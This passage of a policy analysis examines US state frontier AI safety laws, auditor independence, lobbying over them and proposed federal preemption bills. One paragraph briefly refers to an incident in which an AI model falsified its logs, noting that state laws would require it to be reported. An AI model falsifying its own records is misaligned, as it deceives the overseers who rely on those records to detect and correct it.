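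*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, a developer that volunteers for one gains evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if someone later sues over harm. California will therefore have a system for approving auditors but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits but have no such system. Illinois could easily fix part of this problem by accepting California registration as evidence of an auditor's competence.

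Bullock objects that developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would deter a company from hiring an auditor who approves everything. The Illinois Act's independence rules stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but an auditor on a flat fee still wants its contract renewed.

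Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and those audits have not all become lenient. But after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors and punish bad ones. Illinois has no equivalent board, and the act gives its agency no general power to make rules. The NYU Stern Center suggests the agency could issue non-binding guidance, which would help honest auditors more than it would restrain lenient ones. A state could test Bullock's prediction by having an agency assign the auditor and bill the developer.

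CSIS says auditors can also face penalties under the Illinois Act, and worries that this could deter the independent researchers who now do much of this work. The supply of evaluators is already thin. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do. People in the field also change jobs often. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who know enough to do the job.

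Before 2028 nobody can know how many competent auditors will come forward, how much the redacted reports will reveal, or whether companies will make their frameworks vaguer in preparation. Even the first results may be hard to interpret, because if every audit finds substantial compliance, that could mean the companies behaved well, the auditors were lenient, or the frameworks promised very little. A report that lists the tests the auditor checked and the small failures it found would be more believable than one that gives a clean verdict without details.

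### Can states learn from one another?

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Researchers usually learn from such experiments by comparing states. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared its fast-food restaurants with those across the border in Pennsylvania. Researchers can't compare frontier AI laws this way, because each state's law binds the same few companies, which train each model once for everyone.

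The number of companies is small by any count. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the 10^26 threshold in data from the research group Epoch AI, all from xAI or OpenAI. That count is certainly too low, since Anthropic also publishes documents to comply with SB 53, but a few more companies would still be a small sample. If one of them improved its security in 2029, the cause might be an Illinois audit, a New York rule, the European code or a frightening incident at a rival.

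Researchers could still separate some of the laws' effects. An audit report records what the auditor found, and the next one can show whether the company fixed it. Changes in early 2027 are more likely to come from New York's law than from audits a year away. Researchers could also compare companies that already used outside evaluators with those that didn't. If those that didn't changed more after January 2028, the audits would be a plausible reason.

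States can learn more easily about their own institutions. New York will find out whether it can hire people who understand incident reports, and how much it must pay them. SB 53 also set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and other states could judge its results without having to separate them from the effects of other states' laws.

CSIS, which calls the states laboratories, compared six state bills and found that the strictest failed while modest ones became law. It suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final text of SB 53 became a benchmark and other bills moved toward it. This evidence shows what industry and governors would accept, but it cannot show that the modest rules work better, because the stricter ones never took effect.

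The political result may not last either. CSIS's analysis ran through June 2026, when it concluded that shutdown requirements had lost support. The Hugging Face hack came a month later, and OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 reversed its earlier opposition to the law, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted. In November Newsom's administration recommended most of what he had vetoed two years earlier, and more:

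- baseline safety standards written by the state instead of the companies;
- independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- wider incident reporting;
- state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- power to cap recursive self-improvement.

California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 7 December 2026).

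These are proposals, and companies that accept disclosure may fight a shutdown power much harder. But the proposals show that California is trying to replace much of SB 53, which weakens the argument that other states should copy the law as a settled compromise.

California is also moving ahead before Illinois has results. Its bills usually take effect the following January, Moses notes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. An audit law passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits. States do borrow ideas from one another, and CSIS noted that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted the independent verification model before California did. But so far they have borrowed ideas before anyone could know whether they worked. Waiting several years for proof might be worse when AI is moving this fast, but acting this early means states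 are likely to learn less from one another than the laboratory argument implies.

### State officials and public opinion

Officials of both parties have defended the states' right to regulate AI. In May 2025, while the House of Representatives was considering a ten-year ban on most state AI rules, 40 attorneys general urged Congress to reject it. Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia signed alongside Democrats. They objected that the ban would remove protections against known harms, such as explicit deepfakes and deceptive political ones, without replacing those protections. In June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the ban, which they did. When the proposal returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, citing scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children.

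State action also had bipartisan support in Illinois in 2026. The House passed the Illinois Act unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Dougherty. Newsom was more partisan in November, when he accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

However, the attorneys general were mostly defending consumer protection. A federal law that overrode only the three frontier acts would leave most of the rules in their letters in place. Some signatories might accept such a law, and their letters are weak evidence that they want 50 different laws on catastrophic risk.

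Most Americans favor stronger regulation of AI (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*), but the size of the majority depends on the question. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as quickly as possible, 80% chose the rules. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In that poll, 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far".

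The Gallup survey also asked who should write the rules. About half of respondents chose the US government, and only 16% wanted each company to set its own. This casts doubt on public support for letting each company write the framework it must follow, as SB 53 does.

None of these questions offered a choice between state and federal regulation. Someone who wants one strict federal law could give the same answers as someone who wants strict laws in every state. A pollster who asked whether Congress should stop states from protecting children from AI would probably find strong opposition. If the pollster instead asked whether companies should have to follow 50 different sets of rules, many of the same people would probably prefer a single national set.

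## The case for one federal rule, and what matching state laws cannot replace

People who want a single set of national rules disagree about what it should contain. Some want Congress to do more than the states have done. Others mainly want the states to stop regulating, and have spent heavily to achieve that.

### The industry's case and its campaign

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI start-ups, wants Congress to regulate how companies develop models, because the models are sold in one national market. States would punish harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders. The firm objects to SB 53 largely because of the precedent it sets. It argues that if California can regulate development, the other 49 states can too, and start-ups can't afford as many lawyers as Google to deal with all those laws.

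SB 53 spares start-ups most of its duties, so the fear that state rules will burden them is about later laws. A better argument for a federal rule is that letting one state change what companies do everywhere is undemocratic, since an engineer in Texas then has to work under a law passed by California legislators she can't vote out. Matching laws answer part of this objection, because voters in each state that copies the text have a say through their own legislature, but voters in states that decided against copying it still have no say.

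Meta has also warned about inconsistent state rules, although it called SB 53 a positive step. In 2025 it founded its own super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. They focus on state elections, which suggests that Meta expects state legislatures to keep writing AI laws for some time.

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz helps fund, works mostly on Congress. NOTUS reported that the network and its affiliated nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The network's strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". By June 2026 it had backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

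Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. It spent about $8 million against his campaign for Congress, and on 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39.1% to 35.0%. But groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, so most of the AI money in the race backed the losing candidate. Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

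Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections, but the money could still influence legislators it was never spent against. Bores said in his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, that powerful people "decided they wanted to make me an example". A legislator considering a copy of SB 53 might blame his loss on the $8 million spent against him, even though he also lost for other reasons.

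### Does the Constitution already forbid these laws?

The White House went further than most companies in March 2026, when its recommendations to Congress called AI development inherently interstate and said that states should not be allowed to regulate it. The interstate nature of AI development is a good reason for Congress to have power over AI, but it doesn't rule out state regulation, since states also regulate cars and food that cross state lines every day.

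The legal version of the claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct this commerce even where Congress has passed no law. A state law usually fails if it favors local businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, a law that treats both alike can also fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

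The most relevant recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that this effect on other states was enough to invalidate the law, and all nine justices rejected that argument. The justices divided over how to apply the *Pike* test. Five voted to dismiss the case, but a majority kept the test available for future ones.

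After *Ross*, a challenger could not win just by showing that SB 53 changes what companies do outside California. The law doesn't favor local companies, and most of the developers it burdens have their headquarters in the state. The burden is also light, because the leading developers already published much of what the law requires. A state law that reached companies with no connection to the state would be easier to attack, so other states have a good reason to copy New York's territorial limit.

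Matching laws would weaken the constitutional challenge somewhat. Conflicting state demands are among the clearest burdens on interstate commerce, and identical laws mostly avoid them. But a copy brings its state smaller benefits than the original brought California, so a challenger could argue that a tenth identical law would add only paperwork. The state's best reply would be that the law gives it new access to incident reports and the right to sue.

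Congress can override valid state laws whether or not they match, so the larger threat to SB 53 is political.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress's first serious attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in exchange. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI. Negotiators later cut the period to five years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). The final bill left it out.

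President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. He asked two federal commissions to take steps that might override state rules, and called for legislation.

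An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a regulation based on powers that Congress has already granted. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

The best-known federal court challenge was to a different type of law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order had criticized. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it in April 2026. Colorado has since replaced that law with requirements that Bullock calls less onerous. There is no sign of a similar federal suit against SB 53, and bringing one would be awkward because some of the companies the law regulates support it.

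### What the 2026 proposals would do to SB 53

A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws, while a federal ceiling also overrides stricter ones. The main federal proposals of 2026 began as ceilings, but the two newest are floors.

| Proposal | Effect on SB 53 and its copies | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Suspends them for three years | Discussion draft |
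| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Displaces their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In House committees |
| Senate draft, September | Would override state AI laws; exact scope unknown | Negotiations, no public text |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Would override some state laws; wording due to change | Leaked draft |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, 19 November | Keeps stronger state laws | Summary |
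| SAFE AI Act, 19 November | Keeps stronger state laws | Outline |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that a framework must survive changes of Congress and administration, so it needs support from both parties. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the bill doesn't distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them.

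The draft would have suspended any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock expects courts to decide which laws fit that description by looking at their effects, so the clause could cover far more than SB 53 and its copies. He thinks it would almost certainly suspend Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might suspend state laws on children's chatbots. A clause this broad gives child safety groups a reason to oppose a bill about frontier AI.

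Obernolte and Trahan responded with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill preserves state laws that protect minors, regulate the use of AI or apply to businesses generally. But its preemption has no expiry date, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the bill's targets.

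The bill would fix several gaps in SB 53:

- It counts spending on AI as well as revenue, so its main duties would apply to a start-up with little more than $50 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.
- Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt.
- The largest companies would need a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, while the Illinois audit only checks compliance.
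- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The preemption clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less clear than the summary suggests. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects the bill covers. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states create after the bill passes. Under the second interpretation, SB 53 would survive. The sponsors clearly intended the first, and a sensible redraft would make that explicit.

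State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal law, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued the company over the same violations. A state that gave up its own frontier law would therefore lose some independence in enforcement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53's protections against retaliation would probably survive, because they fall outside the three subjects.

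In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters, their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. These provisions go well beyond SB 53, but without knowing which state laws the bill would override, it is hard to judge whether they are worth the loss of those laws.

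Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called the clause overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company had supported all three state frontier laws, but its draft suggests that it too would accept some preemption as part of a federal deal.

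The two November proposals changed direction by preserving a role for the states. Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, although her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text was still to come. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

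Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Smith noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). This makes a weak federal ceiling less likely. But President Trump can veto bills, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal AI law will almost certainly need Republican support. Many Republicans have wanted preemption in return, which makes Maloy's support for a floor unusually valuable to the Democrats.

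### What only Washington can do

Uniform state laws would give developers much of the predictability they want from Congress, but they can't give the public a federal government that understands frontier AI and has legal powers to deal with it, which Bullock thinks matters most. He argues that AI could have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation would then fall to the federal government, which has far more staff and money than any state and is the only body that can realistically run high-stakes national security projects. Because building a competent regulator takes years, he wants Congress to begin now.

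Part of his case is that the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed regulations. Under the June draft, it could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would have helped with frameworks as vague as xAI's. The draft would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke their licenses, none of which Illinois can do.

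If every state copied SB 53, none would gain intelligence about a foreign government's plans to steal model weights, or the power to control exports. The states would also split the few available experts among 50 offices. They could reduce the staffing problem by sharing one technical office, much as insurance regulators pool expertise through their national association, but they would still lack the intelligence.

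The federal government has already restricted an AI model without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised the decision with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process, but takes no position on whether it was wise. The FRONTIER Act would instead require written findings, time limits and court review, which no state could impose on a federal agency.

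These points strongly support a federal law, but they only weakly support a ceiling on state rules. Congress could fund a regulator and let it write rules while leaving SB 53 in place. Developers would have to send some reports twice, which is little extra work. The better reason to accept a ceiling is that a useful federal bill might not pass without one. The decision would then depend on whether the federal rules are worth more than the state laws they displace.

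Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state law "into a federal ceiling". For example, all three state laws would require the developer to report the incident described earlier, in which a model falsified its logs. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft didn't include this kind of deception in its definition of a critical safety incident. Unless the incident fell under another part of the definition, the developer wouldn't have had to report it to any government, and the states couldn't have required a report. The FRONTIER Act restored deception to the definition.

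A ceiling also makes everyone depend on one regulator. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. If his department wrote weak rules and rarely enforced them, states could still sue under general laws, but they couldn't restore their own disclosure and audit requirements. Under a floor, they could keep those requirements until federal enforcement improved.

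The FRONTIER Act could also displace state laws before the federal rules are ready, because its preemption clause has no delayed start and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for licensing auditors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made a similar objection when it told Gizmodo that the June draft would give up state action for federal oversight systems "that do not yet exist". Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect.

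Even a good federal law could become outdated. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, partly because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If models became much more dangerous in 2028, states could not respond and Congress might not act. The June draft would at least have ended its preemption after three years, but the federal center's powers would have expired at the same time. A safer bargain would end the preemption on a fixed date and keep the federal powers in force, so that Congress would have to update its rules to keep the states out.
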